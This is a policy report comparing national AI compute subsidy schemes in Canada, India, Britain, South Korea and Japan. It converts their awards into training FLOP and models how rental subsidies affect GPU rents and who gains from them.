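Canada has a single national scheme. The government allotted it up to C$300 million of a C$2 billion compute strategy to meet firms' near-term needs while private investors built more capacity (Government of Canada, 2025). In November 2026 the government added C$700 million, bringing the fund to C$1 billion (Stan, 2026, *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds*).

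An applicant must normally be a for-profit company registered in Canada, with fewer than 500 employees and a research team in the country. It needs either revenue or at least Series A financing, which is usually a start-up's first large round of venture capital. It also needs a compute contract, which can still be in progress when it applies. The project must involve between C$100,000 and C$5 million of rented compute over up to three years, though a firm with a larger bill can apply for part of it. Training, fine-tuning and inference all qualify, according to ISED's program guide for the first phase.

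The application has two stages. A firm first sends a short statement of interest, and ISED replies within five business days. If ISED finds the firm eligible, the firm submits a full application. ISED's *Application Guide* requires this to include the two most recent annual financial statements, a budget, a commercialisation plan and the compute contract, though a firm still negotiating the contract can send a copy later. ISED weighs the firm's market potential and finances, how far its technology has developed, and the benefits to Canada. The money spreads out partly because ISED also seeks a balance of regions, business sizes and types of owner across all awards, a goal stated on its *AI Compute Access Fund* page.

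A successful firm has 30 business days to accept the offer and cannot change its proposal. It can normally claim only for costs it incurs after signing. It can submit claims for paid bills up to four times a year, and ISED should take no more than 30 business days to check each claim. A firm could therefore wait about four and a half months to be reimbursed for a bill from the first week of a quarter.

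Some firms may have to repay the money. ISED offers non-repayable funding to projects with strong benefits to Canada. Other projects may get a conditionally repayable contribution, which the firm keeps if it meets certain milestones, such as registering significant intellectual property in Canada. A sound project with weaker public benefits may get a fully repayable contribution. If ISED contributes C$2 million towards a C$3 million bill on those terms, the firm has received a loan and still bears the whole C$3 million in the end. A firm with a non-repayable award can add provincial or municipal help until governments are paying 100% of its eligible costs.

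In the first phase, the fund paid up to two-thirds of the bill if the provider counted as Canadian and up to half otherwise. Foreign providers counted as Canadian if they had a registered Canadian company and kept the hardware and data in the country. An American cloud company with a data centre in Canada could therefore qualify for the higher rate. The half rate for computing done abroad was to end in March 2027.

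Under the November 2026 rules, the subsidy rate depends on who owns and runs the provider. BetaKit's *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (2026) reports rates of up to 80% for a "sovereign" provider, meaning one owned, operated and governed in Canada, and 50% for others. *Canada Pours Another $700 Million Into AI Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the others must still be based in Canada. On a C$3 million bill, a firm using the American company's Canadian data centre now pays C$1.5 million, up from C$1 million. If it moved to a sovereign provider at the same price, it would pay C$600,000. The government wants this to create demand for domestic providers and has separately pledged to bring 500 megawatts of sovereign computing capacity online.

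### What the first awards paid for

By late November 2026 the fund had committed C$118 million to 89 firms, an average of C$1.33 million. The first 44 shared C$66 million and the next 45 shared C$52 million, so the average fell from C$1.5 million to about C$1.16 million. The maximum in that phase was C$3.35 million, according to ISED's *AI Compute Access Fund* (2025) notice to applicants.

At the two-thirds rate, an average award corresponds to a compute bill of about C$2 million, which would pay for about 20 H100s running continuously for three years at the baseline price. That is plenty for a company that fine-tunes models and serves a modest number of customers.

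The firms waited a long time for awards. Applications opened on 25 June 2025 and closed on 31 July. ISED had said it would try to decide within 60 to 90 business days, which would have meant December at the latest. Government of Canada (2026) announced the first 44 awards on 12 May 2026, more than nine months after the deadline, and the other 45 in November, almost 16 months after it. Firms may have heard privately before the announcements, but even the first group probably waited about as long as the longest training run that Epoch AI considers worthwhile. In that time, a newer model could appear that already did what a firm had proposed to train its own model to do, and the firm would have no right to revise its proposal.

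The recipients are mostly building products for particular industries. BetaKit's *Feds announce $66 million for 44 businesses through AI Compute Access Fund* (2026) lists SenseNet, which detects wildfires, and Spare, which plans public transport routes. The November group includes Solink, which makes surveillance technology, the virtual healthcare platform myStoria, and Ultimarii, which applies AI to regulatory work. None of these descriptions suggests a general-purpose model. This fits the fund's stated purpose of helping smaller companies bring AI products to market.

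High demand for the fund is weak evidence of additionality, meaning activity that happens only because of the subsidy. Evan Solomon, the minister responsible, called the fund "oversubscribed" in May, but almost any company with a compute bill would like the government to pay half of it or more. The contract requirement makes additionality harder to assess. A firm that has already agreed to rent chips may have intended to pay for them without help. Others may have signed only because they hoped for an award, or used the money to rent more than they otherwise would have. To separate these cases, ISED would need to compare recipients with similar firms that it narrowly rejected.

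### The largest awards converted into FLOP

The table converts awards at the baseline price and utilisation. It includes only the government's money, as if the firm spent all of it on a single run.

| Award | US dollars | H100-hours | FLOP | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenzhou, yearly maximum | $70,000 | 25,000 | 3.6 × 10^22 | 0.04% |
| Chinese city voucher of 2024, upper end | $280,000 | 102,000 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 0.15% |
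| Canada, average award | $0.95 million | 350,000 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 0.5% |
| Canada, first-phase maximum | $2.4 million | 880,000 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3% |
| Canada, maximum at the 80% rate | $2.9 million | 1.1 million | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.5% |
| Shanghai, maximum for industrial models | $5.9 million | 2.2 million | 3.1 × 10^24 | 3% |

Even with the firm's own share included, a full C$5 million project in Canada buys only about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 2% of the frontier yardstick and 0.2% of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The firm could rent about 600 H100s for 90 days, or 50 for three years. It would have to plan for the 90-day rental when it applied, because ISED fixes the funding for each fiscal year.

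In Shanghai, the share of the rent that the firm pays itself could matter more. The manufacturing measures cap the subsidy at 40 million yuan but don't state what percentage of the rent it covers. If it covered 30%, as in the general scheme, a firm that received the maximum would have a total rent bill of about 133 million yuan, or $19.7 million. That would buy 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about the low estimate for Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025. But the firm would pay nearly $14 million of the bill itself, and would still need money for experiments before the final run. Chinese firms also often rent slower chips than the H100, at prices that may differ from the baseline.

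The total budgets are much less modest. Canada's C$118 million and Shanghai's 600 million yuan would each buy about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The full C$1 billion now in the Canadian fund would buy 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for a run about two-fifths the size of Astra's. Both governments had enough money to pay for at least a good part of a frontier-scale run. They chose to help more firms with smaller projects, which may well be the better choice for spreading AI through the economy.

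### Whom the rules leave out

Canada's fund favours firms that have survived their first years but have not grown large. It excludes start-ups that have no revenue and have not yet raised a Series A round. Every applicant must also submit two annual financial statements, so very new companies may struggle to qualify even if they have plenty of money. Companies with 500 or more employees are ineligible, and universities and non-profit laboratories cannot apply as recipients. The fund pays only for cloud services, not for chips that firms run themselves.

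Because the fund requires a contract, it is also least likely to help the firms that most lack access to chips. A start-up that a provider turns away in favour of a bigger customer cannot use the fund at all, however high the rate. In November 2026, Ali Asaria of Transformer Lab said that "Almost nobody has capacity available at any price" (BetaKit's *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026)). This was probably an exaggeration, since 89 firms had won awards and each needed a contract before it could sign.

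Shanghai's rules are more favorable to very young firms, since they reserve the highest subsidy rates for them and have no Series A test. But most applicants still need enough cash to pay for compute rental up front, as well as an auditor and orderly accounts. They must also operate in the city and state on the forms whether each core researcher pays tax there. The AI-town vouchers avoid some of this paperwork, but 1 million yuan buys only about 7 × 10^22 FLOP.

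Both countries' schemes are poorly suited to a company that wants to train a general-purpose model, even when it meets every formal condition. ISED asks applicants for target customers, a clear path to market and evidence that the technology is nearly ready, but such a company may not know what it will sell until it has trained the model. The Canadian call that opened in November 2026 accepts only health and life sciences projects. The Canadian government supported Cohere, a Canadian developer of general-purpose models, outside the fund by backing the company's C$7 billion financing round.

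## Large compute awards to a few chosen developers

Canada's support for Cohere follows the opposite design, in which a government commits a large sum to one or a few developers. India, South Korea and Japan have tried versions of it. They wanted domestic companies to train models from scratch, which a firm cannot do with the twenty chips from an average Canadian award.

### How India sets the price of a GPU-hour

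India's scheme, the IndiaAI Mission, serves both small and large users. It is a five-year programme with a budget of ₹103.72 billion (about $1.2 billion, assuming 88 rupees to the dollar), and it runs a portal where start-ups, universities and public bodies rent chips from private cloud companies. The government sets prices by tender, listing the lowest hourly bid for each type of chip.

According to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Fund of Funds to Support Development of AI Infrastructure* (2025), 19 companies applied to the first tender, and ten reached the price stage. Those ten offered 18,693 GPUs, of which 14,461 were already installed, so at first the tender mostly made existing chips cheaper. The ministry put the average discount from market prices at 42%. It reopens the tender every quarter, and newcomers must match or undercut the listed rates, as it explained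 in *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025).

The average lowest bid across both weak and strong chips was about ₹115 ($1.31) an hour in early 2025. An H100 cost around ₹140 ($1.59), according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government pays 40% of an eligible user's bill, which brings the H100 down to ₹84 ($0.95), about a third of the $2.74 baseline.

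*India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) gives a rate of about ₹65. This is probably the old average minus the subsidy, not a sign that prices nearly halved in a year. Subtracting 40% from ₹115 leaves ₹69, and Business Standard still put the average lowest bid at nearly ₹115 in October 2026.

Users complain less about the price than about what they get for it. Abhijeet Kate of digiCloud Solutions, a consultancy, told Singh that a seven-day cap on leases "creates real operational risk" for fine-tuning. A firm whose job takes two weeks cannot be sure it will have chips for the second week. Kate also said that start-ups often promise their customers long-term fixed prices, so they cannot easily absorb a sudden rise in the cost of compute.

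Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, pointed to past downtime at AIRAWAT, a public AI supercomputer. He also said that much of the available hardware suits inference better than training frontier models. That matters less to most applicants, since Kate estimates that more than 60% of the start-ups requesting access want the chips for inference. Training still uses about 80% of the hours because a few developers run very large jobs.

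The list had grown to more than 38,000 GPUs by 2026, according to Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*. Some of them seem to be idle. A senior official told Business Standard in October that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government now plans to let providers sell to foreign customers at commercial rates. In its latest tender, for 10,000 more GPUs, the government will buy five years of chip time itself and allocate it as users apply. Low uptake at a third of the baseline price suggests that short leases and unreliable service deter users, though it could also mean that few Indian firms need so many chips.

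### Sarvam's 4,096 chips

In April 2025 the Indian government chose Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build a large language model. The government had received 506 applications for model-building support by the end of that month, according to Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models*. It chose three more start-ups in May.

Sarvam received 4,096 H100s from one provider, Yotta Data Services. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* gives the cost as ₹246.71 crore (₹2.47 billion, or about $28 million). The allocation ran for six months, according to the same outlet's *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission's Foundational LLMs*. That makes about 17.7 million GPU-hours at ₹139 each. This rate matches the tendered H100 price, which is a good sign that the GPU count, cost and duration are right.

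At 40% utilisation, those hours could deliver 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of the frontier yardstick. Sarvam got fifty times as many GPU-hours as the average Canadian award would buy, and more than half as many as Meta used to train Llama 3 405B. It also got the chips in a single cluster. NVIDIA, which has a commercial interest in the result, reports near-linear scaling across the cluster, meaning that doubling the number of chips almost doubled the work done.

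Reports differ on how much of Sarvam AI's compute bill the government paid. Outlook Business gives a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore, the same 40% that ordinary users get, but also cites a report that the government covers 100% for developers of foundation models (large general models that others can adapt). *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), from the government's Press Information Bureau, puts the government's "financial and compute support" at ₹246.72 crore. This equals the whole bill, so the 100% report is probably correct.

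In return for the support, Sarvam gave the government debentures, a form of debt, that must convert into shares. The government expects to hold 1–2% of the company, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. That stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million at the $1.5 billion valuation in Sarvam's 2026 funding round, so the government may recover, on paper, roughly what the compute cost.

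### What Sarvam trained

Sarvam announced two language models in February 2026, ten months after its selection, and released their weights for anyone to use. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Sarvam 105B uses 10.3 billion, according to Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B*, and Sarvam 30B uses about 2.4 billion. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* says that the company trained both models entirely on IndiaAI chips, the larger on 12 trillion tokens and the smaller on 16 trillion.

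Assuming six operations per active parameter per token, pre-training took about 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP for the larger model and 2.3 × 10^23 for the smaller. The total is 1% of the frontier yardstick and about 4% of the compute the allocation could deliver. If Sarvam reached only 15% utilisation, the two runs took about 10% of its chip time. Using the whole cluster, Sarvam could have pre-trained the larger model in five days to two weeks.

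The rest of the compute may have gone to the small comparison runs, synthetic data and long reinforcement learning stage that Sarvam describes, and to the speech models it was also building. Final runs took only 10% to 23% of research compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, and a first-time developer might well need more experiments than they did. Still, the award could have supported a run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP and the actual run used 7.4 × 10^23, so a government cannot infer the size of the model from the size of the award.

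Independent tests place both models well behind the frontier. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gave the larger model 18 points and the smaller one 12 on its Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. The leading closed models scored about 57 that spring, and better ones have come out since. Artificial Analysis has also changed the tests in its index and shows no score for Sarvam under the current version, so the 18 isn't comparable with scores from late 2026.

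A comparison with open models of similar size is a better measure of how well Sarvam used its chips. Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air scored 23 on the index and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B scored 33. On a hard test of coding in a terminal, Sarvam 105B solved 1.5% of the tasks, while GLM-4.5-Air solved 20.5%. But Sarvam 105B beat GLM-4.5-Air on the index's tests of agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. It also performed much better than Sarvam's previous model, which the company had adapted from a French one and which scored 8.

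Sarvam's own results are more favorable, with the 105B model beating GLM-4.5-Air on most benchmarks and matching larger models from 2025, such as DeepSeek R1. The independent scores deserve more weight because developers can choose which benchmarks to publish, and Sarvam's results contain at least one inconsistency. For the same coding test, Sarvam lists a rival model from Alibaba at 34.46 in its announcement and 60.9 in its model card.

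The award was mainly for work on Indian languages, where the company reports its best results. It wrote 110 prompts in English, translated them into 22 languages, each in its native script and in Latin letters, and used Google's Gemini 3 to judge pairs of answers. Sarvam 105B won about 90% of its comparisons. A company is likely to do well on a test it designed. But foreign developers have less reason to work on languages such as Odia or Santali, so a modest budget may plausibly achieve more in those languages.

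### The other Indian teams

The remaining early winners proposed large models: 120 billion parameters for Soket AI Labs, 70 billion for Gan.ai, and 14 billion for Gnani.ai's voice model. Free GPUs are of limited use to a developer that cannot pay for data and engineers, and Soket also asked for ₹14.5 crore (about $1.6 million) in cash to prepare training data. Its founder, Abhishek Upperwal, told Inc42 that he expected to get the GPUs but was unsure about the money.

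In November 2026, Chariot Artificial Intelligence launched a language model and a speech model. The ministry counts it among the first four teams, so it was presumably selected under another name. According to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026), the team gave 12 Indian scripts a shared alphabet of 350 letters. This reduced the number of tokens needed for Indian text by up to 2.5 times compared with OpenAI's tokeniser, the component that splits text into fragments. The team also reports a gain of 5–8% on Indian languages for the same compute. If these results hold up in other models, the shared alphabet could be more useful to Indian developers than another model.

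BharatGen, another supported group, built Param2, which has 17 billion parameters and uses 2.4 billion of them per token, according to *Agaram 2.5B* (2026). None of these models is close to frontier scale.

### Whether the award brought in private money

Sarvam raised $346 million in 2026, 87% of all investment in start-ups working on AI for Indian languages (Business Standard, *Sarvam dominates Indic AI funding in 2026 with 87% share*, 2026). The $346 million would buy about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP at baseline prices, seven times what the public allocation could deliver.

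The award may have helped Sarvam raise money, since it could show investors two finished models and they may have taken the government's choice as a recommendation. But Sarvam had already raised $41 million from experienced investors in 2023. As with Canada's fund, only a comparison with rejected applicants could separate the award's effect from Sarvam's existing appeal to investors. The other early winners offer weak evidence that selection alone does not attract capital, because all the start-ups in the sector apart from Sarvam raised $53 million between them that year.

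### Britain's start-up allocations

The British government gives start-ups time on the AI Research Resource, its network of public supercomputers. In the first three months, start-ups submitted more than 200 applications for a total of over 67 million GPU-hours, according to the Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). On H100-class chips, 67 million hours is almost exactly enough for one training run of 10^26 FLOP.

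The average request was at most 335,000 GPU-hours, close to what an average Canadian award buys, even though these applicants were offered free machine time and a similar group of firms in Canada was offered only a share of their bill. Applicants may ask for more than they need when the chips are free, and the government may award less than they request. Still, the requests show that the government could approve all 200 projects or support one frontier-scale run, but could hardly do both.

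Isambard-AI in Bristol, one of the machines in the network, has 5,448 GPUs and would need about 17 months to provide 67 million GPU-hours, even with no other users. In June 2026 the fund announced that it was doubling the compute available to start-ups, which lets it accept more applicants. These include drug discovery and cybersecurity firms as well as companies that want to build frontier models. A company that wants to build a frontier model would gain more from a long reservation on most of one machine.

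### Korea and Japan

South Korea runs both a broad scheme and a narrow one. Under the broad one, its ministry for small businesses secured 264 Nvidia B200 chips, which smaller firms use free of charge through NHN Cloud. The OECD's *GPU provision measures under the National AI Project* (2026) lists 64 for manufacturing projects, 85 for start-ups working with universities and research institutes, 85 for industry-specific products and 30 for first-time founders. A B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so using all 264 for a year at 40% utilisation would deliver about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, but no single firm gets close to that amount.

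The narrow scheme is a national competition to build foundation models. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI. It planned to test them about every six months and drop the weakest until two were left. It eliminated the Naver Cloud and NC AI teams at the first test, in January 2026.

Naver's exit surprised many people because it runs the country's biggest search engine and had been building language models for years. The ministry objected that Naver had used an image-reading component with weights from Alibaba's Qwen models, which broke the rule that teams must train their own. A developer that only wanted the best model for its money would often reuse such a component, but the ministry was judging independence as well as ability, and independence decided the outcome. The ministry then reopened a place and gave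 it to a start-up, Motif Technologies.

The surviving teams produced better general models than Sarvam did. LG's K-EXAONE scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 18 for Sarvam 105B on the same version. That is the best score by any of the publicly supported developers discussed here, but it is still far below the leaders' 57. LG's result is partly due to its parent company's money and to experience, since LG had released several generations of models before the competition. Upstage's Solar Open has 12 billion active parameters and trained on 19.7 trillion tokens, which took about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is twice the compute of Sarvam's larger run but still under 2% of the yardstick.

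Japan spread its money a little more widely. GENIAC, which the economy ministry launched in February 2024, pays for compute in rounds of roughly six months and brings developers together to share what they learn. Ten developers took part in the first round. One of them, Preferred Networks, trained the 100-billion-parameter model PLaMo-100B on 2 trillion tokens. That took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than Sarvam used for its larger model two years later. Preferred Networks reported results competitive with GPT-4 on Japanese tests, but PLaMo-100B did not make it a frontier developer.

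Short rounds suit this kind of project because they let the government stop paying for a team that is doing badly, and because a training run of 10^24 FLOP fits easily into six months. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need a far larger cluster to fit easily in the same time.

### Cohere

Canada made the largest single award. In December 2024 it promised Cohere up to C$240 million towards a C$725 million project to secure compute in Canada, which included buying capacity in a new CoreWeave data centre. At baseline prices, the full C$240 million would buy about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, 90% of the frontier yardstick. The award was more than twice what Canada's Compute Access Fund had committed to its first 89 firms.

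| Award or request | H100-hours | FLOP at 40% utilisation | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, average request | 335,000 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 0.5% |
| Korea, all 264 B200s for a year | 5.3 million | 7.5 × 10^24 | 7.5% |
| India, Sarvam's allocation | 17.7 million | 2.5 × 10^25 | 25% |
| Canada, maximum for Cohere | 63 million | 9.0 × 10^25 | 90% |
| Britain, all requests in three months | 67 million | 9.5 × 10^25 | 95% |

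Cohere mostly sells models that businesses can run privately, so it has never needed to spend the whole award on one very large training run. Most of the project's money came from elsewhere, so the award was closer to a contribution toward a long contract than to a voucher for one year's bill.

The government went further in 2026 by backing Cohere's C$7 billion financing round, which was 29 times the size of the 2024 award. If Cohere spent the whole round on compute, it could pay for a training run larger than GPT-6 Astra's, though it also has to pay for staff, experiments and serving customers. No public award in the table could pay for a run that large. Sarvam and Cohere both ended up with much more private capital than public compute, but it is hard to say how much of that capital government support attracted.

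### The case for concentrating awards

Hari Balaji, a partner at the consultancy EY India, told Singh that India should "concentrate our subsidised GPUs with a few deserving players" because scale compounds in frontier models. One developer with 10^25 FLOP can train a model that none of ten developers with 10^24 FLOP each could build. The ten would train models of roughly similar ability and spend part of their compute solving the same problems. If the one developer releases the weights, as Sarvam did, everyone else gets the model without paying for the training.

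A large compute award works only if the resulting model is better than those people can already download. Sarvam 105B was not better for general use. In April 2026, an Indian company could download gpt-oss-120B, a free model of similar size that scored higher. Sarvam seems to have noticed the demand for foreign models, since in November it began offering customers several, including Chinese ones. Returns to scale favour the developers with the most compute, and Sarvam's $28 million was about an eighth of what Z.ai spent on research compute in a year.

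A defender of the award could answer that nobody should judge a developer by its first large model. Sarvam now has working software, trained staff and data, and says it is ready for "significantly larger" models. Its runs used so little of the allocation that a shortage of chips was probably not its main problem, which makes this experience more valuable. The argument is reasonable, and Sarvam's next model will test it fairly because the company now has the money to train on a much larger scale.

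India's overall spending is an awkward compromise between the two designs. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, cite a count by the news site ThePrint of 304 approvals up to October 2026. Of the ₹12.75 billion that the government had committed, 83% (₹10.58 billion) was for just 16 approvals, all given to builders of foundation models. If that money paid the builders' full bills at Sarvam's hourly rate, it would buy 76 million H100-hours, slightly more than a run of 10^26 FLOP requires. India therefore committed about enough for one frontier-scale run but divided it among several developers, none of which could attempt such a run. Even a single winner would have needed more than two years on a cluster of Sarvam's size.

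### The case against

Governments may choose developers that fail to deliver, because officials have to decide before they know who can build what, and applicants who write good proposals have an advantage. Of India's first four choices, Sarvam delivered within a year and Chariot took about 18 months. In July 2026 the minister's list of notable models also included a speech model from Gnani.ai, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). That is a respectable record for a risky activity, and much of what the teams promised was narrower than a general-purpose model.

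Korea starts with several teams and drops some after testing them. This costs more at the beginning, because the government pays for work by teams that it later drops, but it replaces some guesswork with evidence. Choosing the right test is still a problem, as Naver's elimination shows.

Capture is harder to measure. The Indian government gave Sarvam its chips and expects to own shares in it. The agency behind the national identity system is a customer, and two states are planning data centres with the company. These ties give officials reasons to keep supporting Sarvam even if a better company appears. The Press Information Bureau's account of Sarvam reads much like an advertisement and repeats a minister's remark that the company shows why the future belongs to India.

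The controversy over Sarvam's use of Chinese models tested how closely the government watches the company it chose. Critics asked why a firm with public support was building a business on foreign models. The government denied any misuse, saying that its aid was for developing Indian models and that Sarvam's commercial services were separate. Sarvam said the service ran on GPUs bought with private money, according to Amar Ujala's *Controversy over Chinese models at Sarvam AI* (2026). Even if that is true, free training compute leaves the company with more of its own money for other things. The episode is not evidence of capture, though. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, who criticize the whole policy, see Sarvam's decision mainly as a sensible response to the conditions the government created.

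They mainly object that concentrating awards reduces variety. They want a policy that allows "millions of experiments", including in security, data and chips. By ThePrint's count, researchers, students and fellows received only 0.8% of the committed subsidy, and one approval was worth ₹18. Small groups can also find ideas like Chariot's shared alphabet, so funding fewer groups will probably produce fewer such ideas.

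However, researchers need far fewer GPU-hours than model builders and would get a small share of the money under almost any system, so their small share doesn't prove that the model builders took chips away from anyone. If providers have idle chips, as the official told Business Standard, the government could give researchers longer leases and simpler applications without reducing Sarvam's allocation. The argument about variety would be much stronger in a country where every chip was in use.

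Governments also find it hard to limit awards to a few developers. India chose four developers in spring 2025, had 12 by February 2026 and had identified 20 proposals by July. GENIAC went from ten developers in its first round to 20 in its second and 24 in its third. Even Korea, which designed its competition to reduce the number of teams over time, added a team a month after eliminating two.

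## Who gains from a rental subsidy when chips are scarce

A rental subsidy gives its recipients more money to bid against other renters for chips. If this pushes rents up, part of the subsidy goes to the companies that own the chips. Economists call the split between buyers and sellers the subsidy's incidence, and the share that reaches users as a lower net price the pass-through. A government can choose who receives a voucher, but unless it also fixes the rent, as India does by tender, the incidence depends on how buyers and sellers react to prices.

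### How a subsidy changes the rent

Economists measure those reactions with elasticities. The elasticity of supply, e_S, is the percentage increase in chip-hours offered when the rent rises by 1%. The elasticity of demand, e_D, is the percentage decrease in the chip-hours users want when the price they pay rises by 1%.

Let θ be the share of all chip-hours that the subsidised users rent before the scheme starts. Suppose the government pays them a fixed amount per hour, equal to a fraction s of the old rent. If the old rent is $4 and s is 50%, they receive $2 an hour.

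Now let the rent rise by a fraction p. Users without a subsidy pay p more, so their demand falls by e_D × p. Subsidised users also face the higher rent but get s back, so their net price falls by s − p and their demand grows by e_D × (s − p). Weighting each group by its share of the market gives the change in total demand:

θ × e_D × (s − p) − (1 − θ) × e_D × p = e_D × (θ × s − p)

Supply grows by e_S × p. The rent settles where supply and demand have changed by the same amount, and solving for p gives:

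p = θ × s × e_D ÷ (e_S + e_D)

This is a first-order approximation, so it works best for small changes. It also assumes that both groups of users are equally sensitive to price.

### When nobody can add chips

In the short run, providers may have no more chips to offer. Then e_S is zero, e_D cancels out, and the rent rises by θ × s.

In a hypothetical market of 1,000 chips that each rent for $4 an hour, some renters receive a subsidy of $2 an hour per chip. If the recipients rent 1% of the chips, the rent rises by 0.5% to $4.02 and they pay $2.02, which is 49.5% less than before. If they rent half of the chips, the rent rises to $5, so everyone else pays 25% more. The recipients pay $3, which saves them only 25% even though the subsidy is half the original rent.

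| Share subsidised | Supply | New rent | Recipients pay | Change for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Fixed | $4.02 | $2.02 (49.5% less) | 0.5% more |
| 50% | Fixed | $5.00 | $3.00 (25% less) | 25% more |
| 50% | As responsive as demand | $4.50 | $2.50 (37.5% less) | 12.5% more |
| 50% | Three times as responsive as demand | $4.25 | $2.25 (44% less) | 6% more |

In the first two rows, the supply stays at 1,000 chips, so the subsidy can only move chips from one user to another. If a 10% price change alters demand by 4%, the recipients in the second row go from 500 chips to 550, and the other users drop from 500 to 450. The government spends $1,100 an hour, and the chips' owners collect $1,000 an hour more than before for the same chips.

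The owners gain nearly as large a share of the subsidy when it is small. In the first row, the recipients go from 10 chips to about 12, which costs the government $24 an hour. A price rise of two cents on 1,000 chips brings the owners $20 an hour. The recipients keep almost their whole discount because the other users share the cost, each paying too little to notice. Pass-through can therefore be high even when a subsidy adds no computing power. A government may still be content if it prefers the new users to the old ones.

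Most vouchers cover a percentage of the actual bill instead of a fixed amount per hour, so the subsidy grows as the rent rises, which pushes the rent up further. If demand follows a straight line, a 50% voucher for half of the market raises a $4 rent to $5.33. Recipients pay $2.67, a third less than before, and everyone else pays a third more.

The assumption that all renters are equally sensitive to price could matter too. A large AI company may keep its chips at almost any price, while a start-up may rent many more if they become cheap. Suppose the recipients' price elasticity of demand is 2 and everyone else's is 0.2. With 1% of a fixed supply subsidised at 50%, the rent would rise by about 4.6%, nine times as much as in the simple case, because other renters would give up few chips unless the price rose a lot. Recipients would still save about 45%.

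### How large the subsidised share is

The product θ × s is the government's subsidy spending as a fraction of total spending on chips by all users, so it is easy to estimate the largest effect a programme could have on rents.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were operating at the end of 2025. The total of 20 million mentioned earlier counts chips sold, including some not yet installed. Renting all the operating chips for a year at $2.74 per H100 an hour would cost about $384 billion. Canada's whole fund, Shanghai's 2025 compute vouchers and India's committed subsidies add up to about $950 million. If recipients spent all of that in one year and supply were fixed, rents would rise by about 0.25%, or less than one cent an hour.

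That comparison makes the subsidies look better than they are, because a firm with a voucher cannot rent most of the world's chips. Google and Meta own about a third of them and use many themselves. According to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), which reports data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, large AI labs and cloud companies locked nearly all of the new capacity in 2026 into contracts of up to five years. The market for rentals of under three years almost stopped. If voucher holders could reach only 5% of the world's chips, the same $950 million would raise rents on those chips by about 5%, but recipients would still keep most of the subsidy.

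Requiring recipients to spend their awards with domestic providers can make the relevant market much smaller. Suppose a country's providers rent out 10,000 H100s for about $240 million a year at the baseline price. A fund that pays out $60 million a year, all of it spent with those providers, would raise their rents by 25% until they installed more chips. The same fund would have no visible effect on rents if firms could spend it anywhere in the world.

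A higher subsidy rate for domestic providers has a similar but weaker effect. Canada's new rates are 80% for domestic providers and 50% for others, so a domestic provider could charge up to two and a half times a rival's rent before the customer would pay more by choosing it. Competition between domestic providers should keep rents far below that limit if several of them have chips to spare.

### Rental prices in 2026

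How scarce chips were in 2026 depends on the chip and on the source of the prices. SemiAnalysis publishes one of the longer price histories, and its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the average rent of an H100 falling from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. Contract prices had started rising before then, going from a range of $1.45–$1.95 in October 2025 to $2.10–$2.70 in April 2026. On-demand H100s were sold out from February to April, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes clusters as very hard to rent. SemiAnalysis' *AI Value Capture* puts the rise in one-year contract prices at 40% from their October 2025 low.

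The firm's average barely moved during those months, although its contract prices rose steeply. This is probably because the average gives more weight to the largest clouds, whose rates change slowly, than to neoclouds and marketplaces. The method also rejects implausible jumps and carries old prices forward for a while when new ones are missing, which makes the average steadier but may make it slow to reflect a shortage.

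Prices from the autumn vary even more. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the trading platform Ornn put the H100 at $3.28 on 7 September. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives one mid-October price from completed rentals at neoclouds, the $2.74 this report uses as its baseline, and another from advertisements. The last row below comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which does not name its index.

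| Date in 2026 | Measure | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March (H100), April (B200) | SemiAnalysis composite | $2.80 | – | $3.68 |
| 7 September | Ornn | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 |
| 16 October | Completed neocloud rentals | $2.74 | – | – |
| 12–18 October | Median advertised on-demand price | $3.53 | – | – |
| 28 November | "Implied" rental price | $2.95 | $6.88 | $9.52 |

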